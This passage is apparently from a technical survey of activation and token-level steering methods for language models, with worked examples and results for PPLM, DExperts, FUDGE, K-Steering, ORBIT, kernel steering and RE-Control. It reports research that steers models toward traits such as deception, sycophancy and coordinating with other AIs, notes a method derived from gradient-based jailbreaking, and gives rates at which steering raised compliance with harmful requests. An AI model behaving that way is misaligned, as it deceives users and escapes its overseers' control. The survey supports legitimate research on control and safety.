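| Liu and colleagues: unchanged | 25 | 0.527 | 52.0% |
| Liu and colleagues: PPLM | 25 | 0.520 | 51.8% |
| Liu and colleagues: DExperts | 25 | 0.314 | 12.8% |

PPLM does badly in Liu and colleagues' study, which is the fairer comparison between methods, and weak settings are probably not the reason. Liu and colleagues tried five step sizes and four numbers of repetitions, and chose a step of 0.20, ten times the original one for toxicity. However, they tested these settings on only twenty prompts. They also had to retrain the toxicity classifier to fit the larger model. Because the two studies differ in several ways, we cannot tell from the results how much each difference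 contributed.

### DExperts: reweighting tokens with two small models

DExperts leaves the hidden states alone and changes the scores that the language model gives to possible next tokens. It uses two further language models. One, the expert, has had extra training on text with the wanted attribute, and the other, the anti-expert, on text with the unwanted one. At each step, all three models score every token, and DExperts samples from

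softmax(s + α(s⁺ − s⁻))

where s, s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores from the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. This is the same as multiplying each token's original probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α and rescaling the results to add up to 1, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities from the expert and the anti-expert.

Suppose the text is "The soup was" and the main model gives "cold" a probability of 0.7 and "lovely" 0.3. A positive expert gives them 0.2 and 0.6, and a negative anti-expert gives them 0.6 and 0.2. With α = 1, DExperts divides the probability of "cold" by three and multiplies that of "lovely" by three, without using gradients. After rescaling, "cold" has a probability of 0.21 and "lovely" 0.79. To protect fluency, DExperts considers only tokens in the main model's nucleus, so the expert and anti-expert cannot introduce a word that is implausible under the main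 model.

DExperts reduced toxicity far more than PPLM and was about as fluent, with a perplexity of 32.4 against PPLM's 32.6. The unchanged model's perplexity was 25.5, so both methods made the text somewhat less fluent. Human raters also judged DExperts's output less toxic than PPLM's more often than they judged it more toxic.

The gap between PPLM and DExperts was even wider on sentiment. From neutral openings, unchanged GPT-2 Large wrote positive text 50.0% of the time, PPLM 52.7% and DExperts 94.5%. From openings that the unchanged model had continued negatively in all 25 samples, PPLM wrote positive text 8.7% of the time and DExperts 36.4%. Average perplexity for positive steering was 142 with PPLM and 46 with DExperts. Liu and colleagues attributed PPLM's high average to occasional texts with extremely high perplexity, which suggests that its output was usually fluent but sometimes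 incoherent.

Two features of this test worked against PPLM. Liu and colleagues could not practically retune it for sentiment, and they may have kept the step size they had chosen for toxicity, which was almost seven times the one in the original sentiment experiments. They also averaged over all 25 continuations, so the fair comparison is with the original study's gradients-only condition, not with the 73.7% that PPLM reached with ranking.

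DExperts can also steer a model that is available only through an API. Liu and colleagues applied it to a small version of GPT-3, for which OpenAI disclosed only the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens, and the average maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293. PPLM cannot run through such an API because it needs the model's hidden states and their gradients.

### FUDGE: predicting how the text will turn out

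Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, also reweighted tokens, but with a classifier. Their method applies Bayes' rule one token at a time:

p(next token | text, a) ∝ p(next token | text) · p(a | text + next token)

The last factor is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. To train a predictor for it, Yang and Klein cut each training text at every possible point and gave each fragment the full text's label. During generation, the predictor scores each of the 200 most likely next tokens, and the software multiplies each token's original probability by its score.

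For topics, FUDGE's predictor estimates whether each word on the list will appear later in the text, so FUDGE can choose words that lead up to a listed one. In a sample on space, it generated "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" is not on the list, but it leads easily to "Earth", which is. PPLM's bag of words, in contrast, only measures whether the next token is a listed word.

Yang and Klein repeated PPLM's topic experiment, with the same seven topics and 420 texts per method. Human raters found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic and 45% of PPLM's, and rated fluency at 4.16 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM. PPLM's authors supplied the PPLM texts without ranking them. The 45% is close to the 46.9% that the original annotators gave the gradients-only condition, so the two groups of raters broadly agreed.

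FUDGE's lead was smaller on automatic measures. Its texts contained an average of 0.59 words each from a held-out list of related topic words, compared with 0.48 for PPLM's, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). Fluency was similar, with FUDGE having lower perplexity under one language model (40.7 versus 43.1) and PPLM under another (38.7 versus 42.8).

A harder task was to complete rhyming couplets. Given the first line of a couplet by Shakespeare, the model had to write a second line that had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of 154 attempts and PPLM in none. Yang and Klein found that PPLM's classifiers were very poor at detecting metre and rhyme. They suspected that the last hidden layer, which those classifiers take as input, does not hold this information in an accessible form, whereas FUDGE's predictors take the words themselves as input. However,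 FUDGE's lines scored worse than PPLM's on both grammar and perplexity.

### Whether the guide or the place of the edit matters more

Both DExperts and FUDGE controlled text better than PPLM without editing hidden states. Their guiding models also differed from PPLM's, so these results don't show that hidden states are the wrong place to steer. PPLM used a word list or a single-layer classifier. FUDGE's topic predictor was a small recurrent network trained on ten million GPT-2 texts, and DExperts used complete language models with up to 774 million weights each.

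Liu and colleagues trained PPLM's classifier and the language models that guide DExperts on the same movie reviews, so more training data does not explain DExperts' advantage on sentiment. A complete language model may learn more from those reviews than PPLM's classifier, which is a single linear layer.

The original study contains a comparison that holds the guide fixed. Dathathri and colleagues took PPLM's sentiment classifier and used it to reweight next tokens directly, multiplying each token's probability by the classifier's probability for the text with that token added. This gave the right sentiment 18.9% of the time, no better than the unchanged model, while gradient edits from the same classifier reached 39.6% without ranking. (Annotators judged the two in separate pairings, so the comparison is rough.)

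This is probably because one more word barely changes the classifier's average over the whole text. PPLM makes up for this by rescaling the gradient, but the reweighting did not correct for it. A stronger multiplier might have helped, but the study did not include one for sentiment.

For topics, a crude form of reweighting worked somewhat better. When Dathathri and colleagues multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11, 35.7% of the texts were on topic, compared with 47.8% for PPLM with ranking. Yang and Klein added a fixed bonus to the listed words' scores and got 49% on topic, slightly more than PPLM's 45%, but fluency fell to 2.50 because the model often repeated the list.

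With a weak guide, editing hidden states worked better than reweighting tokens, but reweighting with a stronger guide worked better than both. None of these studies tried editing hidden states with gradients from a strong guide.

PPLM also ranked in the middle in a later comparison on GPT-2 Large. *Plug and Play with Prompts* (Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that PPLM produced the right sentiment 58.3% of the time with a classifier trained on movie reviews and 56.7% with one trained on Yelp reviews. Putting five examples in the prompt gave 52.1% and 70.8%. The paper's own method also follows a classifier's gradient, but uses it to train prompt vectors in advance, which the model then processes before every text. The best version of this method reached 92.7% and 91.7%.

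## Classifiers that read a hidden layer directly

PPLM's gradient passes back through the language model's own layers, which takes time and memory. A simpler design attaches a small classifier to one layer and edits the same hidden state that the classifier takes as input. For each token:

1. The language model runs up to the chosen layer and produces a hidden state h.
2. The classifier scores h, and a backward pass through the classifier gives the gradient of the score with respect to h.
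3. The method adds a small step along the gradient to h. It may repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. The language model's remaining layers process the edited state and produce the next-token distribution.

The gradient is computed through the classifier alone, so the language model needs no backward pass. However, the gradient doesn't account for how the edit will change the text. It shows how to raise the classifier's score, but later layers may make little use of the hidden-state values the classifier relies on.

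### When the direction depends on the hidden state

With a logistic classifier, the simplest kind, this design is close to adding a fixed steering vector. The gradient of log p with respect to the hidden state h is (1 − p)w, which always points along w, so h affects only the length of the step. Repeated steps still add up to a multiple of w. If the method rescales every gradient to the same length, or follows the raw score w · h + b instead of log p, the length no longer depends on h either, and the edit is a fixed steering vector. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) therefore classes steering with a linear classifier as static.

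The vector w may resemble the usual averaged steering vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that if training starts from w = 0, the first step gives w exactly that direction. Later steps can change the direction, because examples the classifier already gets right with confidence count for less.

Linear classifiers with three or more classes are a small exception. The gradient of log p for class k is w_k minus the probability-weighted average of all the class vectors. The probabilities depend on h, so the direction can vary, but only among combinations of the class vectors. PPLM's single-layer discriminator also gets a varying direction, but from the language model's layers. In other cases, the direction varies only if the classifier itself is non-linear.

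The simplest non-linear choice is a quadratic score, f(h) = hᵀWh + w · h + b with W symmetric. Its gradient, 2Wh + w, changes with h. Suppose the wanted states cluster around c = (2, 0) and the score is −½‖h − c‖². The gradient is then c − h, which points from h toward the center of the cluster. At (0, 0) it points right, and at (5, 0) it points left. A fixed vector pointing right would push the state at (5, 0) further from the cluster.

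Zhu and Khalili work out when this flexibility matters. If the wanted and unwanted states follow Gaussian distributions with means μ₊ and μ₋ and covariance matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋, the gradient of the best classifier's score is

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − h) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − h)

This pulls h toward the wanted mean and away from the unwanted one. If both groups have the same covariance, the terms in h cancel and leave a constant vector, so a fixed direction is enough when the groups differ only in their means. Zhu and Khalili also prove that quadratics are the most complex smooth scores whose gradient step is a matrix times h plus a constant. Folding such a step into a neighbouring weight matrix in advance avoids extra computation during generation, but it changes the model's weights. In tests on truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, quadratic steering matched or beat a constant vector.

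Some evidence suggests that real hidden states have more complicated shapes. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress data into short codes, on the hidden states for several concepts. They compared the length of the shortest path between two states along the learned surface with the straight-line distance. The ratio was often far from 1 and differed between concepts. However, they measured the straight-line distance between the compressed codes, so a flat surface stretched by the autoencoder would also give a ratio other than 1. The paper's better evidence is that its method, which steers along curved paths, consistently outperformed a straight-line method on two small models.

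### K-Steering

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) uses a non-linear classifier to steer models toward or away from several attributes at once. Its method, K-Steering, extends work by Kirch, Field and Casper, who used the gradients of non-linear classifiers to jailbreak models.

The classifier has two hidden layers of 256 units each and one output score per attribute. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that makes about 1.1 million weights. Oozeer and colleagues train it on the hidden states at the last token of each example, but during steering they apply it at every position. The quantity to minimize is

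L = −(mean score of the wanted attributes) + (mean score of the unwanted attributes)

and each step changes the hidden state by

h ← h − α γᵏ ∇L

where α is the initial step size, k counts the steps from zero, and γ is a decay rate. With γ = 0.9, the tenth step has a coefficient 39% as large as the first.

The gradient's direction can vary because each unit in the classifier is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, the scores are linear in h and the gradient is constant. The direction changes once h moves far enough to switch a unit on or off.

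L uses the classifier's raw scores, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Its gradient therefore lacks the factor 1 − p, which shrinks a logistic classifier's steps as p, the predicted probability of the attribute, approaches 1. So K-Steering may keep taking full-size steps after the text has the attribute.

A single step of K-Steering only partly avoids assuming that attributes combine linearly, although Oozeer and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid that assumption. The gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients, so one step toward "expert" and "cautious" together is exactly the average of the two separate steps. This still differs from averaging two fixed vectors, because both steps depend on the current state and come from a classifier trained on all the attributes together. But the attributes can interact only over several steps, and the main experiments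 used one.

K-Steering also has a one-step procedure for removing an attribute. If v is the gradient of the unwanted attribute's score, the new state is

h′ = h − 2 (h · v / v · v) v

This is a reflection, which reverses the part of h that lies along v and leaves the length of h unchanged. With h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), the result is (−3, 1), whereas deleting that part would give (0, 1). The formula reverses that part whatever its sign, so it also turns (−3, 1) into (3, 1), which moves the state toward the attribute the edit is supposed to remove.

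### How K-Steering compares with averaged vectors

Existing datasets rarely contain questions that suit several styles at once, so Oozeer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two sets. TONEBANK has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in six tones, such as expert, casual or empathetic. DEBATEMIX has 978 questions, such as whether schools should abolish standardized tests, and ten debating styles, such as appealing to precedent or shifting the burden of proof. The researchers steered Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and compared K-Steering with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds averaged steering vectors. To target several attributes with CAA, they averaged the vectors for those attributes.

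The researchers chose the step size separately for every method and combination of attributes, using a binary search over a range such as 0.1 to 1,024. At each candidate size, the steered model wrote 20 texts and GPT-4o-mini rated their coherence from 0 to 100, where 50 meant a somewhat confused, rambling answer. If more than one text scored below a threshold, which they set between 30 and 60, the search moved to smaller steps. After 12 rounds, they kept the largest step that had passed. This is fairer than giving every method the same step size, but it leaves each method close to the point where its text becomes incoherent.

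To measure success, Oozeer and colleagues trained another classifier on the model's final layer and recorded how much steering raised the probability of the target attributes. These are the average increases on TONEBANK:

| Tones targeted | Method | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | CAA | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| One | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Two | CAA | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
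| Two | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Three | CAA | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Three | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

K-Steering outperformed the other method in every case except Mistral with two tones. Its advantage was largest with a single tone, and neither method had much effect with three.

The classifier used to measure the results has the same design as the one that guides K-Steering. It was trained on different examples, but two similar networks may share mistakes, which would favour K-Steering. As a check, the researchers took the attribute combination with the largest gap between the two methods for each model, dataset and number of attributes, and asked GPT-4o-mini how strongly the texts showed the attributes. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the classifier on which method did better in 10 of 15 cases. Guessing would do at least that well about 15% of the time, and agreement should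 have been easiest in these cases because the gaps were largest. GPT-4o-mini agreed in eight of the ten cases with one or two attributes, but preferred CAA in three of the five cases with three attributes.

K-Steering did not reduce general ability on a small test. Oozeer and colleagues gave two of the models 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. With K-Steering, average scores matched the unsteered scores to three decimal places in all six settings, while CAA lowered Llama's accuracy from 57.3% to as little as 52.8%. Such an exact match across many combinations of tones suggests that K-Steering's edits hardly affected multiple-choice answers. They might hurt performance more on tasks that require long answers.

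K-Steering's advantage over CAA, which uses averaged vectors, disappeared when the researchers edited every layer of Llama-3.2-3B. They tested six pairs of debating styles, steering toward one style and away from the other. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1, combining how often steering succeeded with how strong it was. K-Steering averaged 0.75 and CAA averaged 0.78.

When several steps were taken with a small α, performance kept improving over ten steps, but with a large α the text soon became incoherent and the score fell to zero. For one pair of styles, two steps with α near 3 worked best. Across the same six pairs as before, the best settings used three to eight steps and averaged 0.73, so there is no sign that several small steps work better than one well-chosen large step. The layer also matters. For one pair, the best score was 0.86 with a classifier trained on layer 14, but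 0.52 with one trained on layer 7.

At removing attributes, the reflection beat CAA's version of the procedure in six of ten debating styles. On tones, it tied once and lost five times, most clearly on "expert", by 0.43 to 0.70. CAA's version deletes the part of the hidden state along an averaged vector instead of reversing it. The two methods differ in both the direction and the size of the edit, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two differences.

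### Recognizing an attribute without controlling it

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) found a case where K-Steering had little effect. They trained a small network to navigate a grid from start to goal by either of two routes, then tried to steer it toward the upper one. Without steering, it took the upper route 43% of the time. K-Steering raised this to 45%, as did a random edit.

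At the fork, the network's hidden state is the same whichever route it is about to take. The states differ only after the fork, so the classifier learns to recognize squares on the upper route, which does not show how to make the network choose that route. Poupart and colleagues instead computed the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability back through the network's later layers. They averaged these gradients into a fixed vector that raised the share to 82%.

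This network has no memory, but a transformer's hidden states depend on all earlier tokens. Once a model has begun a reply in an expert tone, the states that a classifier labels as expert probably do influence the next words. The failure may not carry over to tone or style, but it shows that an accurate classifier can still be a poor guide for edits.

### An energy function against needless refusals

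Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes also refuse harmless ones, such as a question about how to treat a burn. In *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) try to correct this with a guiding model called an energy function. It maps a hidden state h to a single number, E(h), which should be low for good states and high for bad ones.

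Good states come from helpful answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones. Bad states come from refusals of harmless prompts and helpful answers to harmful ones. No fixed vector can correct both kinds of mistake, because the first requires less refusal and the second requires more.

In a toy version with two coordinates, x₁ is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and x₂ is 1 for refusing and −1 for complying. The good states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the bad ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the same mean, so the averaged steering vector is zero, and no straight line separates the groups. The non-linear energy E = −x₁x₂ does separate them. Moving downhill changes x₂ in proportion to x₁, which means more refusal for harmful prompts and less for harmless ones. But it also changes x₁ in proportion to x₂. When the model is about to refuse a harmless prompt,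 this lowers the energy by making the prompt look more harmful, which doesn't help the user.

Jiang and colleagues collected the language model's responses to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from a medical safety dataset. A program labelled each response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". For every layer, the researchers then trained a separate energy function, a network with four hidden layers. The training compares one good state h⁺ with several bad states h⁻ and minimizes

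−log [ e^(−E(h⁺)/τ) / (e^(−E(h⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(−E(h⁻)/τ)) ]

where τ is 0.1 and the sum runs over the bad states. With only one bad state, the fraction equals σ((E(h⁻) − E(h⁺))/τ), the same form as the preference formula for reward models. If the two energies are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the bad state's energy is higher by 0.3, the loss falls to 0.05.

During generation, the method moves the newest token's hidden state downhill:

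h ← h − η ∇E(h)

It does this at the layers where the energy function best separated good from bad states in validation. The paper's theory describes one step per token, but the listed settings use 3 to 12 steps at each of 3 to 20 layers. Jiang and colleagues argue that good states barely move because their energy is low. But low energy does not guarantee a small gradient, so only the experiments can support this claim.

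They tested five models on 264 harmless prompts that often trigger refusals, two sets of harmful prompts (JailbreakBench and HarmBench), and general knowledge. Each cell gives the percentage without and with steering:

| Model | Answers harmless prompts | Complies, JailbreakBench | Complies, HarmBench | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 → 78.4 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 1.6 → 2.5 | 47.6 → 47.6 |
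| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 → 82.6 | 10.0 → 10.0 | 10.7 → 9.4 | 68.1 → 68.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.5 → 97.2 | 49.0 → 43.0 | 61.5 → 54.7 | 57.9 → 57.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 → 80.6 | 12.0 → 11.0 | 28.3 → 23.9 | 72.8 → 72.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1 → 84.8 | 14.0 → 10.0 | 20.1 → 18.9 | 76.1 → 76.1 |

The two Llama models refused far fewer harmless prompts. Compliance with harmful prompts fell or stayed level except for Llama-2 on HarmBench, where it rose by about five prompts out of 512. The lead over other steering methods on harmless prompts was small. AdaSteer, the next-best method on Llama-3.1, complied with 81.1% of them, about four prompts fewer, but it raised HarmBench compliance to 13.5%.

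The evaluation and the program that labelled the training responses both searched for stock refusal phrases, so a model that learned to avoid those phrases would score well on harmless prompts even if its answers were evasive or useless. The unchanged MMLU scores make widespread nonsense unlikely, but they do not show that the answers were helpful. In a repeat of the Llama-3.1 experiment with different training prompts, however, MMLU accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

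Jiang and colleagues also tested variations of the design on Llama-3.1. A simpler energy function with three layers reached 78.4% on the harmless prompts instead of 82.6%. When they limited steering to eleven layers, the middle of the network worked best (80.3%) and the early layers worst (74.6%).

### ORBIT: a state-dependent edit without a gradient

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compares K-Steering with a method that uses no trained classifier. For each attribute, ORBIT takes the dot product of an averaged steering vector and the current hidden state. If the result is positive, the state already leans toward the attribute, so ORBIT makes no correction for it. If the result is negative, its size becomes the attribute's weight in the target direction. For example, values of −2 for "expert" and −0.5 for "concise" give a target direction that is four parts expert to one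 part concise.

ORBIT then rotates only the part of the hidden state that lies in the space spanned by the attributes' directions. It turns this part toward the target without changing its length, and can then add a small push along the attributes' directions. Because the weights depend on the hidden state, the direction of the edit does too, even though each attribute has just one averaged vector.

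The comparison used TONEBANK and a new set of questions, TRAITFACTORY, for traits such as humour, deception and sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the answers showed the target attributes:

| Model and target | Unsteered | CAA | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, one tone | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, two traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
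| Llama-3.1-8B, one tone | 3.86 | 5.80 | 4.16 | 6.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one tone | 4.10 | 6.88 | 4.10 | 7.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, two traits | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3.44 |

ORBIT had the highest score in 16 of the study's 18 settings. CAA beat K-Steering in 17 settings and tied with it in the other, whereas Oozeer and colleagues found the opposite with their final-layer classifier.

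K-Steering may have been at a disadvantage. Ghasemi and colleagues used a classifier with 128 hidden units instead of 256, trained it for 5 passes over the data instead of 30, and searched only step sizes between 1 and 32. On Qwen, K-Steering changed neither the scores nor the text's coherence. A search for the largest step that keeps text coherent should have ended near the point where coherence visibly drops, so the limit of 32 was probably too low for that model. The low limit does not explain the Llama results, where K-Steering reduced coherence more than CAA did and still produced weaker attributes.

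### Kernelized Activation Steering

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, follow the gradient of a non-linear score that needs no training. They store hidden states from wanted examples, b, and unwanted examples, a, and score a new state h by its similarity to each group:

f(h) = (mean of k(h, b)) − (mean of k(h, a))

The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two states are. If k is the dot product, the gradient is the average wanted state minus the average unwanted state, which is the usual fixed steering vector. The paper mainly uses k(h, y) = exp(−‖h − y‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With this kernel, each wanted example pulls h toward itself and each unwanted example pushes it away, with nearby examples usually having the most effect. In the toy refusal example, this score can separate the good states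 from the bad ones even though their averages are identical.

Abdullaev and colleagues mention K-Steering as related work but do not test against it. Their comparison with a fixed vector gives a cleaner measure of what a varying direction adds, because both methods use the same examples. They asked Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions with a system prompt that discouraged a certain behaviour, and then steered the model toward that behaviour. These are the average probabilities of the matching answer:

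| Behaviour | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7% | 39.5% | 40.2% |
| Corrigibility | 0.1% | 33.8% | 43.5% |
| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 55.0% |
| Preferring short-term reward | 1.3% | 49.6% | 58.5% |

Neither method had much effect on two other behaviours, sycophancy and survival instinct. For the four behaviours in the table, the fixed vector accounts for most of the change, and the varying direction adds 1 to 11 percentage points.

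The kernel method also increased compliance with harmful requests more than a fixed vector did on two of three models, by 5 and 10 prompts out of 100, and tied on the third. It rescales every step to the same length, so each step moves a token's state just as far even when that state is already close to the wanted examples. Abdullaev and colleagues suggest varying the number of steps from token to token.

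## RE-Control: a value function trained on hidden states

An attribute model can score unfinished text, but an ordinary reward model can't give a reliable score until the response is complete, when it is too late to steer. For example, a reply to a medical question may open well and end with dangerous advice.

RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues released in June 2024, therefore takes its gradients from a value function trained on the language model's hidden states.

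### Text generation as a control problem

Control theory deals with systems that change over time and that an operator can push, such as a robot arm or a self-driving car. Its standard description is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ, ωₜ)

where sₜ is the system's state at time t, uₜ is the push and ωₜ is random noise. Kong and colleagues describe a language model in the same terms. The state consists of the key-value cache H and the pre-logit state z. The prompt sets the initial state, and the noise is the random draw of each token. The function f is the frozen model, which processes the new token and produces a longer cache and a new pre-logit state. The process stops when the model draws the token that ends the response.

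Edits can enter in two places:

yₜ ~ softmax(W(zₜ + uₜ))

(Hₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = f(Hₜ + ΔHₜ, yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token drawn at step t, W is the output matrix, uₜ is the edit to the pre-logit state, and ΔHₜ is the edit to the cache. If both edits are zero, the equations describe ordinary generation.

Every token earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns the reward r of the whole response. The aim is to find the edits that maximize

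E[R] − λ Σ ‖uₜ‖²

E[R] is the average reward over the responses that the edited model might write, and the sum adds up the squared lengths of the edits. The constant λ sets how heavily long edits are penalized. Kong and colleagues include this penalty to limit over-optimization and preserve text quality.

### Learning to predict the final reward

Since the value V of a state is an average over possible continuations, it must equal the average value of the states that could come next. This is the Bellman equation:

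V(sₜ) = E[V(sₜ₊₁)] while the response is unfinished

V(sₜ) = r once it has ended

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", and the model will next draw "cold" with probability 0.7 or "lovely" with probability 0.3. If the average reward is 2 for responses that continue from "cold" and 6 for those that continue from "lovely", the value before the draw is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2.

To learn V, Kong and colleagues had the unsteered model answer each training prompt, saved the hidden state at every token and scored the finished response with a reward model. They then trained a small network to minimize

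L = Σ (V(sₜ) − vₜ)²

The target vₜ is the network's own prediction at the next token, V(sₜ₊₁), except at the last token, where it is the actual reward r. If the predictions for a three-token response are 1, 2 and 4 and the reward is 5, the targets are 2, 4 and 5, and the loss is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

Training treats the targets as constants. Otherwise, the network could reduce the loss by moving each later prediction toward the earlier one, even though the later one is usually based on more evidence. With constant targets, the reward first corrects the prediction at the last token, and repeated passes over the data extend the correction to earlier tokens.

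A single response shows only one possible continuation. In the soup example, the next state has a value of 2 in some training responses and 6 in others. The mean of these targets minimizes the average squared error, so the network's prediction should be close to 3.2 if the data contain enough similar states. The experiments used only one response per prompt, but HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies from an AI assistant, has 161,000 training examples. At up to 128 tokens per response, these give up to about 20 million states.

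Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied two other targets in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. The first follows FUDGE and uses the final reward as the target at every token, so all three targets in the example above would be 5. They proved that, under regularity assumptions and provided that the unsteered model wrote the responses, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss one would use if the true values were known. The second target averages the predicted value over every possible next token, weighted by the language model's probabilities. This removes the randomness of sampling the next token and allows responses from any source, but it requires the model's probabilities during training. RE-Control's target also relies on later predictions, but only for the token that the model sampled.

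### Why the value function describes the unsteered model

In control theory, a policy is a rule that assigns a push to each state. Policy iteration improves the policy in rounds. Each round estimates the value function of the current policy, then changes the policy to favour pushes toward states of higher value. The new policy leads to different rewards, so the old value function no longer describes it, and the next round estimates a new one.

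RE-Control does this only once. The initial policy is to make no edits, so V predicts the reward the response would get if steering stopped now and the unsteered model wrote the rest. But RE-Control keeps editing at every later token. If steering raises the probability of "lovely" from 0.3 to 0.6, the average reward before the draw becomes 4.4, but V still predicts 3.2.

If this error were the same for every hidden state, it would not affect the edits, because they depend on the gradient of V and not on its level. The error matters more when steering would fix some responses but not others. For example, the unsteered model may usually follow "There is no easy way to" with harmful advice, while the steered model would follow it with a warning. V then gives this opening a low value, and the edits steer away from it needlessly.

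A second round would require collecting new responses from the steered model and training a new value function. Kong and colleagues stopped after one round to keep the model close to its original behaviour, and they list further rounds as future work.

### The ascent step

For each new token, the edit starts at zero and grows by gradient ascent:

u ← u + α ∇V(s + u)

The software repeats this update n times, with a step size of α. The output layer then turns the edited state into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them. The backward pass runs only through the value network, which has two or three layers of 4,096 units.

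The edit depends on the text only because the value network V is non-linear. If V were linear, its gradient would be the same at every hidden state, so following it would amount to adding a fixed steering vector, as with a linear classifier's raw score.

The update omits the penalty λ‖u‖². Kong and colleagues argue that small steps and an early stop have the same effect, and a simple case supports them. Suppose that moving the hidden state a distance u toward the peak of V gives V = −½(10 − u)², so the peak is at u = 10. With α = 0.1, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. Five steps give an edit of length 4.1, the same as maximizing V − λu² exactly with λ = 0.72. Thirty steps give 9.6, which matches λ = 0.02. Stopping earlier therefore acts like a larger λ. The match is less exact for a real value network, because the gradient changes direction along the way.

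Unlike PPLM, RE-Control does not divide the gradient by its length, so the size of the edit depends on the scale of the reward. If all of a reward model's scores were doubled, the gradient would double too, and the same α would produce an edit roughly twice as long. Users therefore have to choose α again for each reward model.

Kong and colleagues chose α and n on 1,000 validation prompts. They picked the settings with the highest sum of average reward, diversity (how rarely word sequences repeat) and coherence (how similar the response is to the prompt, as measured by a text-embedding model). The chosen settings varied widely:

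| Model and dataset | Step size α | Steps per token n |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.5 | 30 |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.2 | 200 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 1.0 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 1.0 | 30 |

SHP is a dataset of Reddit questions, each with two comments, one of which Reddit users rated more helpful. At the chosen settings, the steered models' diversity and coherence stayed close to those of the unsteered models, but both fell sharply in tests with much stronger edits.

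### How an edit changes the next token

The general equations allow edits to the cache, and Kong and colleagues outline a value function that could take the cache as input. It would compare a learned vector with every stored key to weight the stored values, then combine the weighted values into one vector of fixed size. They expected cache edits to improve the results but did not test them. In all their experiments, the value function takes only the pre-logit state as input, and RE-Control edits only that state.

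This makes the effect of an edit easy to calculate. Let wᵢ be the row of the output matrix for token i, and bᵢ a constant. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities, or the odds of one over the other, is

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp((wᵢ − wⱼ) · z + bᵢ − bⱼ)

because the denominator of the softmax is the same for both tokens and cancels. Replacing z with z + u multiplies the odds by

exp((wᵢ − wⱼ) · u)

This factor depends only on the edit and the two rows. Suppose the row for "lovely" is (1, 0), the row for "cold" is (0, 1), and the edit is (0.5, −0.5). The dot product is 1, so the odds of "lovely" over "cold" rise by a factor of 2.72. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "lovely" rises from 0.30 to 0.54. With the rewards from the earlier example, the average reward rises from 3.2 to about 4.15.

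Because the cache is unchanged, the edit affects later text only through the sampled token, but one different token can redirect an entire answer. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the easiest way to rise to the top of an organization by lying. Vicuna-7B's steered and unsteered answers share their first sixteen words, up to "as". The unsteered answer continues with "it" and later suggests exaggerating one's accomplishments, while the steered answer continues with "ethical" and explains how lying can damage a career.

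To change which token is most likely, an edit must raise another token's probability relative to the leading token's by a factor greater than the original ratio between them. That factor must exceed 2 if the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and 95 if they have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01. Modest edits therefore change the most likely token mainly where the top probabilities were already close.

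*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* measured how often edits change the most likely token in a related method, AISP. AISP adds random edits to the pre-logit states of a whole response, scores the finished responses with a reward model and moves the next round of edits toward the ones that scored well. In the early rounds, the edits changed the most likely token at only about 10% of positions. RE-Control's rate may differ, but it also edits the pre-logit states.

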